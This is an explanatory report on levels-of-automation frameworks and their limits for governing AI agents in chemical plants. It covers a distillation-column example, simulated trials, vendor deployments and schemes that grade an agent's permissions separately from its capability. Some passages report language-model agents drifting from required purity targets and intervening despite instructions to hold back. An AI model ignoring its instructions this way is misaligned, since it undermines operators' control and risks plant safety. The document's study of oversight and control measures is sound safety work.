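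An average would hide the change. Suppose the column spends 160 hours a year in start-ups and upsets and the other 8,600 in steady running. Even if the levels were equal steps, the average for reflux and steam would be

(8,600 × 7 + 160 × 1) / 8,760 ≈ 6.9,

which is almost exactly the level in steady running. If half of the column's serious accidents began in those 160 hours, each of them would be about 54 times as dangerous as an hour of steady running. Oversight based on the average would be designed for the safer hours.

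No level describes the handover to the operator either. How well the operator copes depends partly on how much warning the controller gives and whether it holds the last reflux and steam values or lets them jump. A company can, for example, require the controller to sound an alarm before it switches off and to hold its last values. It could not derive these requirements from knowing only that the function drops from level 7 to level 1.

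Aircraft pose the same difficulty. An FAA plan for air taxis describes three stages of automation: people control the aircraft directly, supervise it and take over when they wish, or act when it alerts them. Kaliardos notes that the last two stages already sound like current aircraft, whose pilots use automation, take direct control when necessary and respond to alerts.

Some systems are designed to change their level of automation. This adaptive automation shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. A research review for the NRC found generally favourable but limited evidence that it helps operators. An inspector assessing such a system would need to know what triggers each change and whether the operator can refuse it.

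### What people and machines need from each other

Two columns could both be at level 5, where the computer acts only if the operator approves, even if one operator sees a purity measurement and the reason for each proposed change while the other sees only a number and a button. The level is the same because it depends on who makes the choice, not on what information that person has. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), a briefing on the Defense Science Board's findings, lists "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. The second operator is in a similar position, because they are responsible for decisions they lack the information to judge.

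In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that existing ways of dividing work between people and machines, including supervisory control and adaptive automation, all rely on levels of autonomy. Their alternative, coactive design, starts with interdependence, or how people and machines depend on one another to do a job.

In the fuller method that Johnson's group published in 2014, a designer breaks the job into small tasks. For each task, the designer asks who could do it alone and how reliably, who else could help, and whether that help is essential or merely useful. The answers show what each side must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to tell the other to do. Part of the analysis for the column might look like this.

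| Task | What the automation can do | What people can do | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how full the column is during start-up | Calculate it from the flows in and out, unless a meter is wrong | Compare instruments and send someone to look | The program shows its estimate beside the level reading; the operator can mark an instrument as faulty |
| Decide when to open the bottom valve | Check the conditions in the procedure | Find out whether storage has room | The operator tells the program about storage; the program warns when feed has run too long with no outflow |
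| Keep the product pure in steady running | Hold the tray temperature | Test the product in the laboratory | The test result reaches whoever corrects the temperature set point |

The last row describes a loop that runs in automatic but still depends on a person. If the company stopped the laboratory tests to save on staff, the column would look more automated while its product drifted off target.

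This analysis is more useful than a level for deciding on controls, because each entry in the last column can become a requirement that an inspector can check. But it takes much more work. The designer needs data on what people and machines can do, and may still overlook a dependency. At Texas City, the designer would have had to consider that the level instrument and the separate alarm might both fail. The method also doesn't rank systems, so a regulator responsible for 500 plants couldn't use it to decide which to visit first.

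### Automation and human control on separate axes

Another alternative is to use two scales. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls this trade-off unnecessary and plots automation and human control on separate axes. He illustrates the four combinations of high and low with pumps that give hospital patients pain medicine. The column examples are not his.

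| Automation | Human control | Pain pump | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Delivers a fixed dose at regular intervals | A valve locked in one position |
| High | Low | Chooses doses from sensors and the time of day, but can't sense how much pain the patient feels | A safety trip |
| Low | High | Gives a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total | An operator setting every valve by hand |
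| High | High | Responds to the trigger, works out a suitable dose, explains its limits and reports to a hospital control centre | An AI that moves valves within limits that operators set, and that they can stop at any time |

The controller at Yokkaichi comes close to the last row. The second axis distinguishes it from a controller with no off switch. Sheridan and Verplank's list can't make that distinction.

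Airbags and pacemakers have to act before a person could respond, so Shneiderman accepts low human control for them but asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. This is close to the rule that more autonomy needs stronger governance, except that the stronger measures apply where high automation is combined with low human control, not to high automation in general.

The second axis is less well defined than the first. Shneiderman says that researchers still need objective measures of both control and autonomy. A defender of levels could also argue that the most advanced pump has functions at different levels, since the patient decides when to ask for a dose and the machine decides how much to give. On that reading, two axes conveniently summarize the separate functions, but they can hide details just as one axis can. For example, a system might be rated high on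 human control because its operator can stop the AI, even if the operator can't tell when to stop it.

Shneiderman also rejects a central idea of Johnson's group, that a computer can be a "co-active partner". He regards the computer as a tool and wants responsibility to stay clearly with people. The practical difference may be small, because both approaches require that people can see what the machine is doing and direct it.

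### What levels are still good for

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, debated the value of levels in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the best-known scales, wrote the lead article. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports some of the criticisms he listed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. He still wanted to improve the levels by adding to each one its expected effects on people's performance, workload and awareness, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

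According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued for keeping levels on the grounds that they are handy and that researchers had nothing better to offer designers. The two critics replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't handy, especially for safety-critical design, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Their first point depends on disputed evidence about how well operators supervise automation. They are right about the second, because a misleading model can be worse than no model.

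Christopher Wickens defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that researchers could answer some of the concerns by simplifying parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others. Mica Endsley, another developer of automation scales, kept the level of automation as one variable in a broader model that also covers the display and how people interact with the system. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level list, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

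A year later, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) arranged the competing methods by project stage. It recommended levels of automation for the early concept, when a team is considering which jobs people and machines could do, and a more detailed version for the detailed design. For testing and operation, it listed other methods, including Johnson's. This is a sensible compromise for designers, but it gives little support to using levels for governance, because much of the testing, monitoring and inspection happens in those later stages.

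Levels are also still useful for communication. Kaliardos accepts that the car levels may suit their descriptive purpose, and a manager can convey a plant's general direction in a few words by saying that it is moving from level 2 to level 3. Problems arise when someone treats that summary as a specification.

The ten-level list still works for a single function at a particular moment, which is closer to its original use. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the idea that a system is either automated or not, and that guidance on system design "was never intended in the original paper". The levels have definite meanings for a single function, so a company could reasonably require a review before anyone moves the reflux controller from level 5, where it needs approval, to level 6, where it acts unless vetoed.

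It could also record each function's level in each condition, as in the table for the column. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that splitting levels up by function and circumstance risks describing unique situations instead of giving designers general predictions. That is a serious drawback for a theory of design but not for an inspector, who needs an accurate description of a particular column. Four functions in three conditions make only 12 entries, and the inspector can ask what would happen if each one went wrong.

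## What changes when an AI agent chooses its own steps

An inspector can record the level of automation for each of a column's functions in each operating condition, because engineers know the functions and conditions in advance. An AI agent chooses its steps while it works, so nobody can complete such a record until the job is over.

### An agent on the propane column

A hypothetical agent supervises the propane column. It can read plant data, run a simulation, message the operator, change a few set points if the operator approves, and send work orders to maintenance. The analyser shows that the top product has fallen from 95% propane to 94%, and the shift supervisor types an instruction to bring it back to 95%.

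The agent reads the past day's trends and concludes that the column has too little reflux for its current feed. It proposes raising the reflux set point by 3%. The operator approves, and the agent writes the new value into the control system. Forty minutes later the upper trays are cooler, as they should be when the product gets purer, but the analyser still shows exactly 94.0%. The agent concludes that the analyser is stuck. It changes its plan, estimates the purity from the tray temperatures instead, and orders a repair.

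The table gives each step a level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list.

| Step | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read trends | The agent picks the measurements, and its log shows which ones | 8 |
| 2. Diagnose | The agent settles on one cause and reports it | 7 |
| 3. Propose | The agent recommends one set point | 4 |
| 4. Obtain approval | The operator agrees | 5 |
| 5. Write | The agent enters the approved value | 5 |
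| 6. Reject the analyser | The agent stops using the reading, and its log shows this | 8 |
| 7. Change the plan | The agent switches to tray temperatures, and sends a message only if its instructions call for one | 9 |
| 8. Order maintenance | The agent sends the work order and tells the operator | 7 |

A company that wants one level for this agent could choose the lowest, the highest or the average. The lowest is 4, which describes an adviser whose suggestions people carry out themselves, but this agent wrote the set point and sent the work order. The highest is 9, which describes a system that acts and may tell nobody. That does not describe how the agent handled the reflux, the only part of the process it changed. Choosing 9 could also lead the company to demand approval for every step, and an operator approving dozens of harmless data requests may stop reading them.

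The average is 53/8 ≈ 6.6. This rounds to level 7, where a system acts and then reports, but only two of the eight steps work that way. The average also depends on how finely someone divides the job. Counting the proposal, the approval and the writing as one step at level 5 raises it to 7.3, although the agent has done the same things.

If the analyser had been working, the agent might have finished the job in the first five steps, which average only 5.8. Its permissions would have been the same, and nobody could have known beforehand which average would apply.

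Even the full table omits the most serious problem, which is that an approval can outlast the reason for it. The operator approved more reflux because the analyser read 94%. If the analyser was stuck, the product may have been at 95% all along, but the extra reflux is still in place and wasting steam. The operator may not learn that the reason for the approval has gone. A sensible rule would end an approval when the evidence behind it fails. No level can express this rule, because it concerns how step 6 affects step 4.

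### Who decides what comes next

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) comes from research on how organisations handle work such as invoices and loan applications. It distinguishes who performs each activity from who orchestrates the process, which means deciding what happens next and seeing the work through to the end. A single scale from manual to automated combines these two roles. A person, a rule-based system or an AI agent can fill either one.

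In their example, a detective hands some tasks to a database search and others to an AI that looks for patterns in digital evidence. The detective still orchestrates the investigation, however many tasks the machines perform. The table uses invented examples to apply the same distinction to the column.

| Who decides the order | A person performs the step | A fixed program performs it | An AI agent performs it |
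|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The operator opens a valve by hand | The operator puts the pressure loop in automatic | The operator asks an agent what caused an alarm |
| A fixed program | A start-up program waits while someone checks a valve | The start-up program opens the valve | The start-up program asks an agent whether a trend looks normal |
| An AI agent | The agent asks the operator to approve a set point | The agent starts a prepared shutdown procedure | The agent reads trends and revises its plan |

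The operator's approval of the reflux change was one step in a process that an agent ran. The ten-level list puts that step at level 5, where a person makes the decision. The operator decided whether the reflux would rise by 3%, but the agent had already chosen which trends to read, which cause to accept and when to ask the operator.

Dumas and colleagues distinguish automation from autonomy much as the US nuclear regulator does. They add that an automated system may have to stop or ask for help when it meets a situation that no procedure covers. They set out a position but don't test it. The model also doesn't account for the consequences of an agent's actions, so an agent that orders stationery and one that restarts a reactor would both be in the bottom row.

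Many products sold as agents belong in the middle row. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, describe how a global bank compared ten agent platforms. They distinguish a workflow, in which designers fix the order of the steps and a language model fills in some of them, from a system in which the model directs the order. Most of the company systems they observed were workflows. They advise buyers to look for the least autonomy that reliably does the job. A plant could often follow this advice by moving an agent up one row in the table. For example, a fixed program could require an analyser check before anyone considers changing the reflux.

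### Certifying software and certifying behaviour

An agent that can take any of five actions at each of eight steps can follow

5⁸ = 390,625

different sequences. A simulator that needed ten minutes for each would take more than seven years to test them all. A hundred simulators could finish in about four weeks, but actions also come in different sizes. With ten versions of each action, such as ten possible changes to a set point, there would be 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, sequences. The engineers would then have to repeat the tests for different feeds, weather and equipment faults. Testing every path in advance is not a practical way to approve an agent.

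*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that certifying an AI agent's software doesn't certify its behaviour. Ordinary automation follows a fixed order and can produce only a limited range of outputs, so engineers can work out its behaviour at design time and certify it along with the software. An agent's next action, by contrast, depends partly on chance, on its memory, on what other agents have done and on inputs that no set of tests covers.

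Ordinary programs can also have too many paths to test. A start-up program with 30 yes-or-no checks has 2³⁰, or more than a billion, possible paths. Engineers can still approve it because they can read its rules and reason about all the paths at once, which matters more than how many paths there are. For example, if one line stops the feed whenever the bottom valve has been shut for an hour, that line applies on every path. A language model has no such line for engineers to read.

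Experiments with simulated plants show how easily an agent's behaviour can change. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes. In 6 of 10 runs, the model gradually abandoned the required purity. Changing one line of its instructions prevented this in all ten runs.

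Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, gave language models a written summary of a chemical plant's condition. In one scenario, when the summary listed the target and actual product grades as separate figures, the model did nothing and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference between them, the model corrected the grade to within 0.2 points.

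Neither change altered the model, its permissions or its level of automation. A certificate for an agent would therefore have to cover its instructions, tools and data format as well as the model, and would need review whenever any of them changed.

Sources disagree on whether it should also cover the agent's memory. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a critique of how regulators define AI agents, point out that most agents run on a model whose internal numbers don't change during use. What people call learning is usually stored text that the software feeds back to the model. They worry that regulators will demand recertification because an agent has supposedly evolved when nothing in it has changed. But stored text can change what an agent does. If the column agent saves a note that the analyser tends to stick, it may ignore a correct reading a month later, even though the model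 is the same. On this point, Telukunta and colleagues' account is more useful to a plant owner.

Telukunta and colleagues add that approving one agent reveals little about how several will behave together. Two columns, each with its own agent, might draw steam from the same pipe. If both agents increase the steam within their limits, the pressure in the pipe falls, and each may diagnose a fault in its own column. This could happen even if each agent had passed every test on its own and neither agent's level of automation had changed.

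### Approving the steps and approving the outcome

Asking a person or a program to approve each step as it comes up avoids having to predict the whole sequence. But a high success rate for each step can still produce a poor success rate for the job. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the chance that the job succeeds is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

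If an agent takes 20 steps to finish a job, and each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, nearly one job in five will fail, even though someone checking the steps would find almost all of them correct. For the whole job to be 99% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable. Ali and colleagues recommend running an agent on the same task several times and measuring how often all the runs succeed. An agent that succeeds on 82% of runs has a 37% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

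Real agents can do better or worse than this. An agent that reads the results of its actions may notice and repair a mistake, which raises the success rate. But errors are often linked. If the column agent's diagnosis is wrong, its proposal and the set point it writes are wrong too, and an operator who accepts the diagnosis will probably approve both.

A job can also fail even when every step looks acceptable. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested this on a simulated plant with a reactor, several vessels and a recycle stream. The AI models could adjust nine set points, switch on prepared control loops, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. They could not move valves directly. Before a set point or control loop was changed, the software checked the change against fixed limits and simulated the next six hours with and without it. The simulation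 used the plant's exact condition and the disturbance affecting it, information that no operator of a real plant could have.

Four model configurations supervised 156 runs, each covering 48 simulated hours. Three runs ended in an automatic shutdown, although every step the models carried out had passed the check. Alhazmi's paper is inconsistent about whether the check rejected other proposals in those runs. In one of the three, the plant would have recovered without help. The model diagnosed several faults at once and took five steps over about six hours. Together, these steps set off a slow oscillation that drained a vessel about seven hours after the last step. The check missed this because it examined one step at a time and covered only the next six hours. In another run, the model identified the right cause, but half an hour later it switched its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had never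 happened, and acted on that.

The language models had three shutdowns in 156 runs. The plant's basic control loops alone had 15 in 39 runs, but conventional advanced control and a simple table of rules both had none in the same 39. Advanced control also made more product than any of the language models. The models were better than the rule table at naming the cause of a fault, so they could be useful as advisers even where they don't improve control.

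The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing, despite instructions to hold back. Only one of those interventions caused a shutdown, but an operator asked to approve such steps would get a plausible request each time, with no obvious reason to refuse. A level of automation specifies who approves an action, but not whether the action is needed.

In Rosenthal's column, an agent did well at one task and badly at another with the same permissions. When the column had to reach new purity targets away from its usual conditions, the agent's error was little more than a third of a conventional predictive controller's. When a disturbance hit a column that was already on target, the agent's error was about ten times the controller's. A plant could sensibly let such an agent handle changes of product and leave disturbances to the conventional controller,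 although both tasks would have the same level of automation.

Rosenthal also tested a check that simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any proposal that would break one of nine limits. It cut the worst errors by more than 90%, but it acted only after purity had started to drift from its target. In a larger set of runs, 534 of its 590 interventions happened because the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit. At those settings it blocked sound proposals along with bad ones, so engineers have to design the check and the target together.

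The kind of check also matters. When Vyas and Mercangöz put agents in charge of their simulated plant, three of the four language models, with their proposals checked, reduced plant stops from 18 in 20 fault scenarios to between 5 and 8. The smallest model did worse when a language model judged its proposals (15 stops) than with no check (13), but a check based on fixed rules reduced its stops to 7. In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action available to the agent would have kept the plant running.

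In one of their faults, which resembles the stuck analyser, a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low and misled the ordinary control system. The simulated safety functions used the true pressure, which no real sensor is guaranteed to report. The simulation also paused while each agent worked out its response, so the results don't show whether the agents were fast enough for a running plant.

### Agents in operating plants

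Reports from real plants in 2025 and 2026 are less detailed than the simulations, and most come from suppliers. The most ambitious trial was at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the control system platform from that trial, in June 2026. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the platform's agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations, through recommendations and automated decisions. That description fits any level from 4 to 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's list. To govern the system, Borouge would need to know which decisions the agents can make alone and which equipment those decisions can affect.

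The trial took place in live production. Process Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* gives estimates of potential gains, not measured savings, from the company's press release: up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. Honeywell's head of process automation said the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production", but Borouge still planned more work to demonstrate the technology and decide whether to extend it.

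Honeywell also said that early pilots predicted abnormal events 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms”* (2026). That could give operators time to work out a response. As a further benefit, Honeywell expects each operator to be able to cover more of the plant and less experienced operators to be able to run it. The people checking the agents' decisions would then have less time and knowledge to do so.

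Other products give agents less direct influence over the process. In September 2026, the software company ControlRooms launched a system of four agents. According to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, they detect problems before conventional alarms do and help plant staff resolve them. In November, Siemens launched an agent that explains, checks and writes control logic for process plants. This agent doesn't run a plant, but a mistake in its logic could stay in a control system for years, or spread to several plants if engineers reuse the logic. Cassels (2026), in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*, reported a similar move by Emerson, another large automation supplier, on 1 December.

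Suppliers also use the word "agent" for simpler systems, such as Yokogawa's learning controllers at the Fadhili gas plant.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) gives the clearest account of an agent's limits. It describes a test plant that dries air for industrial use, with commercial equipment and an assistant based on a language model. When set points are changed automatically, the plant's software limits the value itself, the size of each change, and the total change per hour and overall. It also enforces a wait between changes. One humidity sensor in the drying chamber reads high, so the plant doesn't use it for judgements. The plant's operators had already identified this bad instrument, whereas the imaginary column agent had to find one in the middle of a job.

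The published evidence supports using agents to spot trouble, suggest causes and help engineers. It gives much less support to letting them change a plant without approval, because the Borouge figures are projections and the best-documented trials are simulations.

### A change of kind or a change of degree

Osmond and Jego think regulators are mistaken to apply the idea of "levels of autonomy" to agents. The EU's AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and NIST's AI risk management framework describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous. On such a range, a chatbot and an agent differ only in how much people take part.

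Osmond and Jego argue that the real difference between a chatbot and an agent is how the software is built. A chatbot produces text and stops. In an agent, a program reads the model's text as a command, carries it out with a tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job is done. Removing people from a chatbot's operation doesn't make it an agent, because it can still only write. Osmond and Jego use the term "levels of autonomy" fallacy for the error of treating this difference in kind as a difference in degree. In practice, if strict rules began only at level 4, they could fail to cover a level 3 agent that already plans and uses tools.

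The argument works against a scale that measures only human involvement. In a process plant, however, a repeating loop alone can't explain the difference, because the column's pressure controller has always read a result, acted, and read again. The controller never chooses a different kind of action, while the agent went from adjusting the reflux to questioning an instrument and ordering a repair. The agent differs in kind because it combines the loop with a free choice among tools.

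Treating agents as a different kind of system doesn't rule out grading them against one another. Osmond and Jego themselves provide a basis for grading when they write that an agent's capacity for harm depends on its tool permissions and the design of its loop, both of which its developers set. Permissions can be ranked if each grade includes everything in the one below. The lowest grade might allow an agent only to read data, and higher grades might let it also propose set points, then write them with approval, and finally write them alone within limits. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests a similar path, with agents starting as advisers on non-critical matters before they control anything directly.

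Limits also help with the 390,625 sequences. Suppose the control system lets the agent move the reflux set point by no more than 3% from its starting value. The set point then stays within that range whichever sequence the agent follows, so engineers can test how the column behaves across the range. This restores part of what Telukunta and colleagues say certification has lost, because engineers can read and certify the limit even though they can't read the model.

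The limit on an agent's actions has to be in software that the agent can't change. Osmond and Jego describe an agent as strictly bounded by both its instructions and its tools, but instructions are a much weaker limit than tools. Alhazmi's models often acted despite instructions to hold back, but they never moved a valve directly because they had no tool for it.

An agent's level of autonomy is harder to grade when permissions don't build on one another. One agent might be able to change the reflux but not order maintenance, while another can do the reverse, and neither clearly has more autonomy. Ali and colleagues recommend labelling each tool before any testing, according to what it can reach, whether its effects are reversible and how severe they could be. Reading a temperature and changing a set point would then get different treatment even when the same agent does both.

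Labelling each tool separately can still leave out the effects of using tools together. Ordering maintenance seems harmless on its own, because a person does the work and can question the order. But if a technician takes the analyser out of service while the agent is raising the reflux, the column loses its direct measurement of purity just when the agent is trying to change it. Whoever grants the permissions has to consider that combination, even if each tool would be acceptable alone.

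## Schemes that grade permission separately from capability

The same language model can run one agent that only reads a column's data and another that changes the column's set points. An agent's capability depends on its model and tools, but the company that deploys it decides its permissions. Some scales for AI tie the two together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, describes one in which systems gain autonomy as their general capabilities advance. Several newer schemes grade permission, or allowed autonomy, separately.

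### Levels named after the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice, so a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They name each level after the role left to the user.

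| Level | User's role | What the user can do while the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action |
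| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

This fixes one fault in Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level list, which doesn't show whether a person can stop or take over a system once it has begun to act. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions that an agent's tools allow. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but can do little harm. But Feng and colleagues don't grade the range of actions, so two L4 agents can differ greatly in the damage they could do.

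The levels also assume a single user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. For the agent on the propane column, that was the shift supervisor, who typed an instruction and did nothing more. The agent is close to L5 if judged by the supervisor's role, but at L4 if judged by the role of the operator, who approved the reflux change. Engineers had the same difficulty when they applied the car industry's levels to plants.

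The user can be another AI agent. An agent that takes every instruction from a second agent would be at L1, the lowest level, even though no person is involved. A company that used these levels for oversight would have to record which human, if any, is the user.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used products. They relied on public documents and developers' comments and did not test the agents. Most products cover a range of levels. The same chat product can be at L1 in ordinary conversation and between L3 and L5 during a long research task. HubSpot's tool for building business agents is at L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent, and at L5 once the agent runs automatically in response to events.

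Developers of 20 of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that act autonomously have no documented stop control, although an off switch is the only control that Feng and colleagues leave to the user at L5. An inspector therefore can't infer from a product's level that it has an off switch, and has to check.

### A certificate for the highest permitted level

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given a particular model, instructions, set of tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests.

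It is hard to prove by testing that an agent will never exceed its level. Suppose a certificate says that the column agent always asks before it changes a set point. Even if the agent asked in all 300 tests, it might still fail to ask in about one job in 100. But if the control system rejects every change that lacks an operator's approval, the inspector can examine that rule directly. A certificate would be more convincing if it covered such limits as well as the agent's behaviour.

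Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it is at L5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help in later rounds until the agent succeeds, and the agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This test is the wrong basis for a certificate because it measures capability, which the scheme was supposed to keep separate from permission. An agent that could restore the column's purity alone would score L5, even if the control system required approval for every change. The test could still help a company avoid giving an agent more independence than it can handle. Feng and colleagues report no trial of either the certificates or the evaluation.

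### ExxonMobil's two scales

The framework from Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil gives every system two grades, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for allowed autonomy (A1 to A5).

| Grade | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | What a failure looks like at this A level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does single tasks when a person asks | One wrong result, which that person corrects |
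| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Advises, while people take all the actions | Bad advice that leads to a worse decision |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a set task | Carries out several steps under supervision | An unwanted action, which people may be able to reverse |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal | Works within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step | A mistake in the goal or the limits |
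| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions under policies that people authorised in advance | A failure of policy or accountability |

Reviewers first assess a system's capability, which limits the permission it can have, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk at a given permission level is acceptable, and consider a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application. A better model therefore never gets more permission automatically. Most of the judgement is needed to decide what risk is acceptable, and for that the framework relies on the company's existing risk questionnaire.

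Zheng and colleagues also tie permission to accountability, writing that an agent should not operate above the level of accountability its organisation is prepared to accept. At A5, responsibility stays with the organisation that delegated the authority. This improves on the plant ladders, which assign responsibility only at their lower levels, but it still doesn't make a specific person responsible. The law can also assign responsibility elsewhere. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy.

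Reversibility matters most at A3, where each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the harm. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a software repository as reversible because the repository keeps earlier versions, but they say commands to an industrial chemical process are not reversible.

The column shows why this is a sensible default. An operator can return the reflux set point to its old value in a second, but that doesn't correct the product that has already left. If the feed is 100 tonnes an hour, about 41 tonnes of propane leave the top each hour. If operators take 40 minutes to notice a bad change, the column will have produced about 27 tonnes of propane at the wrong purity. The plant can distil it again, using more steam, but no similar step can undo an overflow during start-up. A company could therefore grade reversibility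 by how long people have to notice a mistake and how much correcting it would cost.

ExxonMobil has used the framework on two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It has a supervising agent and four specialised agents. The designers limit their reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains. Each specialised agent is at C3. Together they can turn the request "find and fix data gaps" into a search, a diagnosis and a repair, so reviewers put the whole system at C4.

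The company limits it to A3. A repair job that reloads missing data can corrupt data that other systems rely on, so a person approves consequential actions and can reverse them. Reviewers accepted A3 because people can check the results against the original data, the chains of reasoning are short, and the repairs are reversible. They also considered A2 acceptable, and the company can move between A2 and A3 without reassessing capability. But according to the paper, a bad repair could introduce errors that nobody notices. Restoring the data would not undo decisions people had already made based on those errors.

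The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It is at C3 but has permission only to advise (A2). There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and a company can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that reviewers can use the framework and explain their decisions. Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates or compare results at different permission levels, so the cases don't show whether the levels were right.

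The capability ceiling is a poor fit for plant control, because a valve controller needs to be reliable at one narrow task and general reasoning ability is a poor test of that. The C1 grade includes many traditional machine-learning systems. The AI on the Yokkaichi butadiene column doesn't plan or use tools, so it would probably be at C1. That would limit its permission to A1, where a system acts only when a person calls on it, but it has moved valves by itself for more than four years. The paper says elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but its table of ceilings doesn't allow this.

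### Which controls come with a higher grade

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve properties, including autonomy, authority to act, scale of possible harm, reversibility and sensitivity of data. It also records the user-role level from Feng and colleagues. A single score of 3, or a level of L5, puts the agent in Tier 3, which has the strictest controls. This rule is meant to keep several low scores from hiding one serious risk, as they would in an average.

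The scheme also uses an average score to help separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but the average has no effect because Tier 1 requires every score to be 1, and any score of 2 puts the agent in at least Tier 2. The twelve properties allow 3¹² = 531,441 combinations of scores. One gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2 and the other 527,345, or 99%, give Tier 3. Real agents don't have random scores, but the scheme does little to distinguish agents with one serious risk from agents with ten.

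The result also depends heavily on who does the scoring. In the framework's own examples, agents that make purchases and payments score 1 for authority to act, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A score of 3, which the rubric gives for full authority to execute transactions, would move them from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The framework describes its example scores as illustrative and the scoring as subjective.

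*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) comes closest to the rule that more autonomy needs stronger governance. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes six levels, from 0 to 5. As the level rises, someone more senior has to authorise the system, and reviews become more frequent, from perhaps once a year at level 1 to once a week at level 4. He considers level 5 unsuitable for companies today.

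*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages. An agent first advises, then works jointly with people, then does limited tasks under review, and finally operates more independently within set policies. At every stage the company keeps activity records, makes decisions traceable and maintains human oversight, but people are less directly involved as the agent proves reliable.

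| Scheme | Controls at lower grades | Controls at higher grades | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustX | Tier 1: documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs | Tier 2: limits on behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring. Tier 3: outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly board approval | Example scores for seven types of agent |
| Reavis | Level 1: a person approves each action. Level 2: a person approves a plan and can pause it | Level 3: software blocks actions outside set limits. Level 4: continuous monitoring, a fast kill switch, executive approval | A proposal for discussion |
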